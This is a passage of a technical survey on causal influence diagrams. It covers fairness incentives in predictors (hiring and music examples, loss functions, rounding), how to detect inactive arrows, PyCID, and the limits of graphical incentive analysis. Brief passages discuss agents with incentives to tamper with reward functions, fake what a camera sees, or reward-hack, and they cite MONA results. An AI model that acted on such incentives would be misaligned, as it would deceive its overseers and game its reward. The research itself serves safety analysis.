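To prove the other direction, Ashurst and colleagues construct models that have the incentive. When a directed path leads from the input to the label, they use an extreme version of the hiring test. Gender completely determines the input, and the input changes the pass rate from 0.49 to 0.51. The label gap is only 0.02, but the prediction gap under zero-one loss is 1. They choose the loss function as well as the probabilities, so a flagged diagram may be harmless under the loss the designers use.

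The graphical test for a response incentive requires a directed path from the attribute to the prediction. The test for introduced variation requires only an open path between the attribute and a requisite input, which can run through a common cause. Suppose the sensitive attribute is religion, and the region where applicants grew up affects both their religion and their degree. If the probabilities match those of the hiring test, zero-one loss again introduces a variation of 0.588. But changing an applicant's religion would not change their degree or their prediction, so there is no response incentive, and either kind of unfairness can occur without the other.

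### Losses whose best prediction is the expected label

Ashurst and colleagues then restrict the loss function to P-admissible losses, meaning those for which predicting the expected label, given the inputs, is always optimal. Squared error and cross-entropy (a common loss for predicted probabilities) are P-admissible, but zero-one loss is not.

For P-admissible losses, the incentive requires two further conditions. The sensitive attribute must not be an input, and it must be d-connected to utility given the inputs. Together these mean that the diagram allows the attribute to have value of information. The proof compares the average prediction for a group a with its average label:

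$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid a] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{inputs}] \mid a\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{inputs}, a] \mid a\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a].$$

The first step uses the loss function, and the last step holds for any probabilities. The middle step holds if the attribute adds no information about the label beyond what the inputs provide, either because it is itself an input or because the inputs d-separate it from the label. In both cases each group's average prediction equals its average label, so the predictor introduces no variation.

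In the hiring test, the degree blocks the only path from gender to the test result. The diagram allows introduced variation under the general graphical criterion, but the narrower criterion rules it out for squared error. The narrower criterion covers fewer models because the type of loss is fixed. An analyst who knows the diagram and the type of loss can therefore rule out introduced variation without knowing any pass rates.

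The narrower test can still flag too much. Ashurst and colleagues prove that the test's conditions are necessary for the incentive, but they don't prove that every diagram meeting those conditions has a model with the incentive.

### The music test

Squared error can introduce a disparity between groups in a model's predictions even when the labels have none. In the second example, a model predicts whether students will pass the final test in a music course. Its only input is their result on an initial test that is biased against women.

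Half the men and half the women have high musical aptitude. The final test is fair. Regardless of gender, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of the others pass it, so half of each gender passes. In the initial test, all high-aptitude men pass, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students of either gender, 5% pass. Overall, 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women pass the initial test.

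- **Zero-one loss.** The best predictor repeats the initial result, which gives a prediction gap of 0.05.
- **Squared error.** Students who passed the initial test have a 0.905 chance of passing the final one, and those who failed have a 0.095 chance. The prediction gap is 0.05 × (0.905 − 0.095), or about 0.04.

Both gaps are entirely introduced, because the label gap is zero. The initial test is a collider on the diagram's path gender → initial test ← aptitude → final test, so gender is informative about aptitude once the initial test result is known. A man who failed must have low aptitude, whereas a woman who failed may have high aptitude, because the test unfairly fails some high-aptitude women. A predictor without gender as an input has to give both the same score.

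Making gender an input removes the incentive under any P-admissible loss, because one of the two extra conditions no longer holds. The table shows the best predictions under squared error.

| Initial test | Gender hidden | Gender visible, men | Gender visible, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.136 |

With gender visible, the average prediction is 0.5 for both groups. (Ashurst and colleagues print 0.01 for men who failed, but their probabilities give 0.05, and the averages would not match otherwise.)

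The remedy equalises the average predictions for men and women, but not the predictions for men and women with the same test result. Women who passed the initial test now get a prediction of 0.903 instead of 0.905, which is lower than the prediction for men who passed. Higher predictions for women who failed offset this on average, but Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that high-aptitude women who passed may find it unfair.

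The next table compares five designs. The last column covers the case where gender affects the initial result for only 5% of students, all of whom have high aptitude and would pass as men but fail as women.

| Inputs and loss function | Introduced variation | Mean squared error | Students whose prediction would change with their gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial test, zero-one loss | 0.05 | 0.095 | 5% |
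| Initial test and gender, zero-one loss | 0.05 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Initial test, squared error | 0.04 | 0.086 | 5% |
| Initial test and gender, squared error | 0 | 0.085 | 100% |
| No inputs, squared error | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |

Adding gender as an input under zero-one loss doesn't change the predictions, because passing the initial test still makes a final pass more likely than not for both genders. Under squared error, adding gender closes the gap between the groups but makes every student's prediction depend on their gender, which a designer concerned about counterfactual fairness would consider worse. Withholding the initial test satisfies both measures but leaves the model nothing to predict from.

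### Yes-or-no decisions

Employers and universities usually need a yes-or-no decision rather than a probability. Rounding a predicted probability at 0.5, which amounts to using zero-one loss, can produce a gap between groups that was absent under squared error.

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a company that previously hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. An automated system that predicts these rates from gender and rounds them to 0% or 100% hires every man and no women. Of the resulting 100-percentage-point gap, 2 points come from the past decisions and 98 from rounding. The system already uses gender as an input, so the remedy from the music test does not prevent this gap.

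Plecko and Bareinboim extend this split to separate causal pathways, such as a direct effect of gender and an effect through qualifications. Under certain causal assumptions, gender has the same effect on an optimal probability score as on the real outcome along each pathway, so if its effect on the final decisions differs, the difference comes from rounding. US discrimination law may allow an employer to use a factor that disadvantages one group if the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that regulators should also specify whether rounding may enlarge the resulting disparity.

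Ashurst and colleagues suggest randomising instead, so that an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.51 has a 51% chance of acceptance. This keeps the gap at 0.012 in the hiring test. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a similar example with ambiguous images of healthcare workers, where the training data has twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that samples its labels classifies two-thirds of them as nurses, while one that always picks the more likely label would classify all of them as nurses.

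Randomising makes predictions less accurate. In the music test with gender visible, it keeps the gap at zero but raises the share of wrong predictions from 9.5% to 17%. It can also give two students with identical records different decisions.

Moving the threshold is another option. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) reports that changing the threshold alone cut one measure of amplification in image labelling from 0.040 to 0.001. In the hiring test, a threshold of 0.48 would pass everyone and remove the gap, though an employer with few vacancies could not use it.

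### Separation and sufficiency

Two established fairness criteria are related to introduced variation. Separation requires predictions to be independent of the group among people with the same outcome. For pass-or-fail outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1, it implies that

$$\text{prediction gap} = \text{label gap} \times (\text{average prediction for passes} - \text{average prediction for fails}).$$

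The size of the factor in brackets is at most 1, so separation rules out introduced variation. Sufficiency requires outcomes to be independent of the group among people with the same prediction. Swapping predictions and outcomes in this argument shows that if a pass-or-fail predictor satisfies sufficiency, the gap between groups in its predictions cannot be smaller than the gap in the labels.

The hiring test under zero-one loss satisfies sufficiency, since 51% of the men and 51% of the women with a predicted pass do pass. But it badly violates separation, because among applicants who would pass, the model predicts a pass for 81% of the men and 21% of the women. An auditor who checked only whether predictions were equally reliable for both groups would miss this disparity.

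According to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), rounding scores generally violates sufficiency, even if the scores are the true probabilities. The paper gives a method for finding the most accurate classifier that satisfies sufficiency. By the result above, the gap in such a classifier's predictions is at least as large as the gap in its labels, so the method does not remedy introduced variation.

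### Effects that group averages hide

A predictor can narrow the overall gap while penalising one group in a new way. Ashurst and colleagues illustrate this with a model that imitates human reviewers' scores for job applicants' résumés. Maths and statistics degrees are equally valuable, and reviewers start from a score of 5 for both, but unfairly add 1 for men and subtract 1 for women. The model's only input is the degree. Men make up 80% of maths graduates, and women make up 80% of statistics graduates.

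Under squared error, the best prediction is 5.6 for maths graduates and 4.4 for statistics graduates. The average gap between men and women falls from 2 in the labels to 0.72 in the predictions, so the introduced variation is −1.28. But the model gives statistics graduates of both genders lower scores because most of them are women, which the human reviewers did not do.

To detect this, Ashurst and colleagues compare effects along particular paths. The effect of gender through the degree is 0 in the labels and 0.72 in the predictions. They call the difference a path-specific introduced effect. Making gender an input would eliminate this difference, because the model would predict 6 for every man and 4 for every woman. But it would also reproduce the reviewers' full bias, so this remedy makes sense only if the labels are fair.

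### How often random models show the effect

Ashurst and colleagues generated random six-node models to estimate how often introduced variation occurs when a diagram allows it. Among 1,000 models whose diagrams pass the general test, introduced variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% under zero-one loss. Among 1,000 whose diagrams pass the narrower test, it exceeded 0.01 in 16% under a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of nodes or the density of arrows made little difference.

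Ashurst and colleagues used a software library that *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes. Users can set the number of nodes, the share of possible arrows to include and the maximum number of arrows into a node. The library then draws diagrams until one meets these constraints. Ashurst and colleagues drew the probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate sets of probabilities that add up to 1.

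The simulation shows that the effect does not depend on carefully chosen numbers like those in the hiring test. With 1,000 draws, the sampling error is only about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. But the percentages are not the probability that a real hiring system introduces variation, because real systems don't come from this distribution. Random probabilities also almost never leave an arrow exactly idle, while designers can do so on purpose, as with the counterfactual oracle's coin toss.

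The cutoff treats a model with an introduced variation of 0.011 the same as one with 0.588. The 80% of models below the cutoff include any that introduced a little variation, as well as those that reproduced or reduced the label gap.

The 20% and 16% figures come from different sets of diagrams, so the drop between them does not measure the benefit of changing the loss function. The second set leaves out every diagram in which a P-admissible loss is guaranteed to remove the incentive. Measuring the benefit would require applying both losses to the same models.

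As with response incentives, a predictor fitted to a small sample can show the effect without an incentive. In the hiring test, estimated pass rates of 0.53 and 0.47 would give a prediction gap of 0.036 under squared error, three times the label gap. Plecko and Bareinboim found a possible real case in COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They detected no direct effect of race on actual reoffending in data from Broward County, Florida, but did find one on the tool's scores.

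Training choices that the diagram leaves out can also affect group disparities. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses a different measure, which compares the gap in test error between groups under a shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. It finds that sharing a model can widen the gap even when the groups are equally large, and that there may be a best training time or penalty on large weights for avoiding this. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), image classifiers amplified bias more as the training set shrank, then less when it became very small.

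## Recovering the missing information and deciding how far to trust it

The assumptions in a causal diagram lie in its missing arrows, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out. Drawing an arrow commits the analyst to very little, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such diagrams "non-committal" about the functions behind them. An ordinary diagram therefore cannot show that an arrow is sometimes inactive. Extended diagrams can, and an analyst with a fully specified model can also calculate the incentive directly. If either method shows that a flagged incentive is absent, the analyst still has to judge whether it will stay absent.

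### Recording inactive arrows

Boutilier and colleagues store a variable's probabilities in a tree instead of a table. If a lawn depends on rain and a sprinkler, the tree can split on rain first. The rainy branch ends immediately at 0.9, while the dry branch splits again on the sprinkler and ends at 0.2 or 0.9. The sprinkler does not appear on the rainy branch, so its arrow to the lawn is inactive when it rains.

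A tree can also hide an inactive arrow. When the sprinkler is on, the lawn is healthy with probability 0.9 whether or not it rains, so the arrow from rain is inactive in that context. A tree that splits on rain first does not show this, because rain lies on every branch. Splitting on the sprinkler first would show it but hide the other inactive arrow.

*Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Pensar, Nyman and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by labelling the arrows. An arrow's label lists the values of the target variable's other parents for which the arrow is inactive. The arrow from the sprinkler gets the label "rain" and the arrow from rain gets the label "sprinkler on", so a single diagram shows both facts. If a label covers every possible combination of values, the arrow never has an effect and the analyst can remove it. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) applies a similar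 idea to utilities. Its algorithm creates a utility node for a variable only if the variable's own contribution to value is not always zero.

Another option is to draw a separate diagram for each context. Pensar and colleagues take an example from Geiger and Heckerman, in which a guard classifies people as workers, visitors or spies. Spies always wear badges, visitors never do, and female workers wear them more often than male workers. The diagram for workers therefore has an arrow from gender to badge, and the diagram for spies and visitors does not. Together the two diagrams need 9 probabilities, compared with 11 for a single unlabelled diagram.

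The options and observations available in a decision problem can also depend on the context. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) discusses a power company that can build an advanced reactor, a conventional one or none. The company can test the advanced design first, but if the result is bad, regulators will not license that design. An ordinary influence diagram has to keep the forbidden option with a huge penalty attached, and it needs an artificial "no result" value for the test. The equivalent decision tree has 144 scenarios, of which only 21 can occur.

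Penalizing a forbidden decision, rather than removing it from the model, can distort an incentive analysis. The definition of a control incentive counts alternatives that no sensible agent would choose, so the forbidden decision can create an incentive however large its penalty. *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (Qi, Zhang and Poole, 1994) instead adds a function that lists the options available in each information state, which lets an analyst leave the forbidden decision out of the comparison.

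Nielsen and Jensen (2000), in *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems*, use asymmetric influence diagrams, which have labels showing when a node or an information link is present. Such a diagram suits the grade predictor that receives a student's school only if the student got their place by lottery, because the link from school to prediction can be labelled "lottery". To solve the diagram, Nielsen and Jensen split it into ordinary subproblems and work backwards through them. Thwaites and Smith (2017), in *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games*, start from a decision tree and merge the points that have identical futures. The shape of the resulting chain event graph shows independencies that hold only in some contexts.

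### Deleting inactive arrows and testing again

Once the analyst knows which arrows are inactive, the graphical test can use that information. Boutilier and colleagues devised the basic procedure for d-separation. Adapted to control incentives, it works as follows:

1. Choose a context, meaning a set of values that the agent might observe before it decides.
2. With those values fixed, find every arrow whose head no longer depends on its tail, whatever the values of the other parents and the background variables.
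3. Delete those arrows.
4. Look for a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.
5. Repeat this for every context that can occur.

If no path remains in a context, the agent has no control incentive on X there. The soundness proof for the original test still applies because the decision cannot change what the agent has already observed, so the context stays the same throughout the nested counterfactual. If a path remains, the agent may or may not have the incentive.

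Step 2 requires the functions to ignore the inactive parent. Equal probabilities are enough for d-separation but not for control incentives. For example, a fair coin determines whether W copies the decision D or reverses it. X copies W, and utility is 1 if X equals W and 0 otherwise. There is a control incentive on X, because utility would fall from 1 to 0 if X took the value it would have had under the other decision while W stayed as it was. An analyst who looked only at probabilities would miss this incentive. D has no effect on the probabilities of W, so the analyst would delete the arrow D → W and find no path.

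In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent observes its position before it moves, so the analyst can delete the arrow from its action to the next reward parameters whenever the user and both tiles are out of reach. If the agent has only one action left, deleting that arrow removes every path through the parameters. If it has more, the path through its next position remains, and the analyst cannot delete the later arrows in advance because whether they can be deleted depends on where the agent goes.

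Reinforcement learning research offers ways to estimate from data where an action has an effect. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that can move an object only when touching it. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer and colleagues (2021) measure how much an action reveals about the next state, given the current one, and reward agents for reaching states where they have influence. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) counts an action as a cause only if two policies for choosing it lead to different probabilities for the next state. Both methods could help an analyst find candidates for deletion, but they cover only one step and compare probabilities instead of functions, so neither can establish that a control incentive is absent.

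The analyst can sometimes reason by cases even when the agent doesn't observe the context. The counterfactual oracle does not see its coin toss, but its answer cannot affect the toss, so the analyst can draw one reduced diagram for heads and one for tails. Neither diagram has a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so the incentive is absent. Pensar and colleagues note that reasoning by cases can reveal independencies that no single application of the separation test finds.

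The same method works for the response incentive on race when the predictor is given the school only for lottery students, provided that changing a student's race cannot change which diagram applies to them.

### When the decision sets the context

In the recommender model, a label on the arrow from opinion to clicks can show that the arrow is inactive for apolitical posts. Deleting the arrow removes every path through opinion, but the resulting diagram applies only if the recommender chooses apolitical posts. That choice depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out.

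*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) presents a format for models of this kind. The format ties each arrow to an action and gives each variable a separate equation for every action that directly affects it. It shows what each action would activate, but an analyst still has to work out which action is best.

The analyst therefore has to solve the model first, then use the optimal decision to choose which arrows to delete. Even then, deletion is safe only for arrows between X and utility. The nested counterfactual uses the alternative decision to work out X, so the analyst has to keep any arrow on the way to X that the alternative would activate. For example, political posts might start arguments among a user's friends that change the user's opinion. Apolitical posts don't start those arguments, but the analyst still needs the arrows that represent them to work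 out what opinion political posts would have produced.

### Calculating the incentive with PyCID

PyCID, the Python library that Ashurst and colleagues used for their simulation, can do much of this calculation. Fox and colleagues describe version 0.2.6, released in 2021. Users enter the diagram, the possible decisions, and a table or function for each other variable. The library then finds an optimal policy and calculates its expected utility, including under interventions. It can also quantify the value of information.

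PyCID's functions for response and control incentives use only the graph. Fox and colleagues list numerical versions of these two tests as future work because such versions require structural causal models. PyCID converts user-supplied functions into conditional probability tables, which do not keep the background variables.

In simple diagrams, an analyst can get around this limitation. For the three-node recommender with policy π, the nested counterfactual is

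$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{O_d}] = \sum_o P(O_d = o)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_o].$$

PyCID can calculate both factors. The first is the probability of each opinion after posts d, and the second is the expected number of clicks when an intervention sets the opinion to o. When political posts polarise users with probability 0.8 and d is apolitical posts, the formula gives 0.3 clicks, which matches the earlier calculation.

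The formula can fail if a variable between the decision and X also affects utility by another route, as W does in the coin example. The analyst then has to add the background variables as ordinary nodes and make a second copy of everything between the decision and X. One copy follows the policy, the other follows the alternative decision, and both use the same background variables.

An analyst who finds a difference under one optimal policy also has to check every policy that ties with it, including those that randomise. Rounding can break ties or create false differences. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3 in standard computer arithmetic, so a program should use exact fractions or allow a small tolerance.

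Large problems soon become impractical. A probability table for a variable with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 rows. An agent that can move in four directions has more than a million fixed plans of ten moves, and far more policies that respond to observations.

### The case for trusting the diagram

Designers often lack the numbers that a calculation requires, especially before they have trained the system. Everitt and colleagues say one strength of the graphical approach is that it supports formal conclusions without these numbers. They add that designers often know the causal structure, because much of it follows from their own choices about the agent and its objective. When designers know the structure but not the numbers, a flagged incentive is best read as a possibility that nobody has yet ruled out. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* calls what its method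 infers "(potential) incentives".

The graphical verdict also remains valid when the numbers change, as long as no arrows are added. An agent that becomes better at tampering may gain an incentive it lacked before, even though the diagram is the same. A calculation that found no incentive for the old agent may therefore not hold for the more capable one, but incentives ruled out by missing paths remain ruled out.

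A further argument for caution is that inactive arrows may be rare. Meek (1995), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, proved that almost all probability distributions that fit a graph contain only the independencies that d-separation implies. Take the chain D → X → U, where each variable is 0 or 1. Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be the probabilities that X is 1 after D = 0 and D = 1, and let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the probabilities that U is 1 after X = 0 and X = 1. Changing D from 0 to 1 changes the probability that U is 1 by

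$$(x_1 - x_0)(u_1 - u_0).$$

U is independent of D only if this product is zero, which requires $x_1 = x_0$ or $u_1 = u_0$. The values that satisfy such an equation have zero volume in the space of all possible values. Meek showed that every independence the graph does not imply requires the probabilities to satisfy a polynomial equation of this sort. There are finitely many such independencies, so all the exceptions together still have zero volume. Drawing the probabilities at random from any smooth distribution would therefore have zero chance of producing an exception.

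In this small diagram, the product also equals the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, so a random model would almost certainly have a control incentive on X.

### Why the result does not settle the matter

Meek's theorem concerns statistical dependence, but a variable can affect utility without changing the optimal decision. Suppose an agent can see a fair coin before choosing between two options, and each of the four combinations of coin and option has a utility drawn at random between 0 and 1. In almost every such model, utility depends on the coin. But each option is equally likely to be best after heads, and likewise after tails, so in half of all models the same option is best both times and seeing the coin is worth nothing. Small changes to the utilities usually don't change this, because it requires only that the same option have the higher utility both times,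 not that any utilities be exactly equal.

The premise is also open to objection, because designed systems are not random draws. Zero volume in the space of possible models does not show how often people build such systems on purpose. Boutilier and colleagues observed in 1996 that independencies of this kind were common enough for two commercial modelling tools, one from Microsoft, to include special features for entering them. But those features served experts writing down their own probabilities, so they are weak evidence about systems that learn from data.

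Learned components are a harder case. A neural network trained to predict clicks would probably give slightly different predictions for moderate and polarised users even if their true click rates were equal, unless the designers withheld users' opinions and every possible proxy for them from it.

Data cannot prove that two rates are exactly equal. If 18,000 moderate and 18,000 polarised users each saw one apolitical post, the measured difference in click rates would still have a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point. Meek suggested that near violations, where a dependence exists but is very weak, are the interesting problem for anyone working from data.

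### Margins and exact equalities

How far to trust an absent incentive depends on what would bring it back. In some of the earlier examples, there is a margin:

- The reward function update that gives +1 for the rock and 0 for the diamond remains harmless as long as the diamond's new value stays below +1.
- With zero-one loss and pass rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the grade predictor has no response incentive on race unless the lower rate falls below 0.5.
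- With pass rates of 0.51 and 0.505, the hiring model does not enlarge the gap between men and women, but a fall of slightly more than 0.005 in the lower rate would make it do so.
- In the four-step corridor, the agent cannot reach the tile in time, but one more step would create a control incentive on the reward function.

In others, the absence rests on an exact equality:

- The replacement reward function that pays 1 for a finished task and 0.5 for an unfinished one creates no control incentive only because the original also pays exactly 1 for a finished task.
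- The reward for moving up, right and stopping gives no incentive to control the camera's view, but any extra payment for diamonds on camera would create one.
- When political posts polarise 30% of users, the recommender has no control incentive on opinion only because moderate and polarised users click on apolitical posts at exactly the same rate.
- The counterfactual oracle has no control incentive on the company's fate only if there is no chance that its answer becomes public after tails.

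In these last four cases, a small enough change restores the incentive without changing the best decision. For example, if the camera reward included an extra c per diamond, the honest plan would receive 1 + c per step and the faking plan 4c. The control incentive would be present for any c above zero, but the faking plan would receive more only if c were above 1/3. An analyst who reports only that the incentive has returned would make a small leak or added reward sound more dangerous than it is.

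Ties are more fragile. When political posts polarise exactly half of users, or a replacement reward function always gives exactly as much reward as finished work, even the smallest change in favour of the harmful option makes it the only optimal choice.

An exact equality can still deserve more trust than a margin. If a reward program has no access to the camera, its designers can check this in the code, and the equality holds until someone edits the program. A pass rate 0.1 above a threshold may drift below it within a few years without anyone deciding to change anything. The analyst therefore needs to know what keeps each number where it is and how far it could plausibly move while the system is in use.

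Correctly identifying an agent's incentives is not enough to predict how it will behave once trained. Heath (2026) reported that two versions of MONA both avoided reward hacking but differed greatly in how often they did the task as intended. Stating an incentive in a prompt may also have little effect. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two language models on 60 tasks, for a total of 240 runs, and found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated more resources while the models were running raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. Su argues that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's own decision problem, so a diagram may predict the agent's behavior poorly if its utility node represents a reward that is only mentioned in a prompt.
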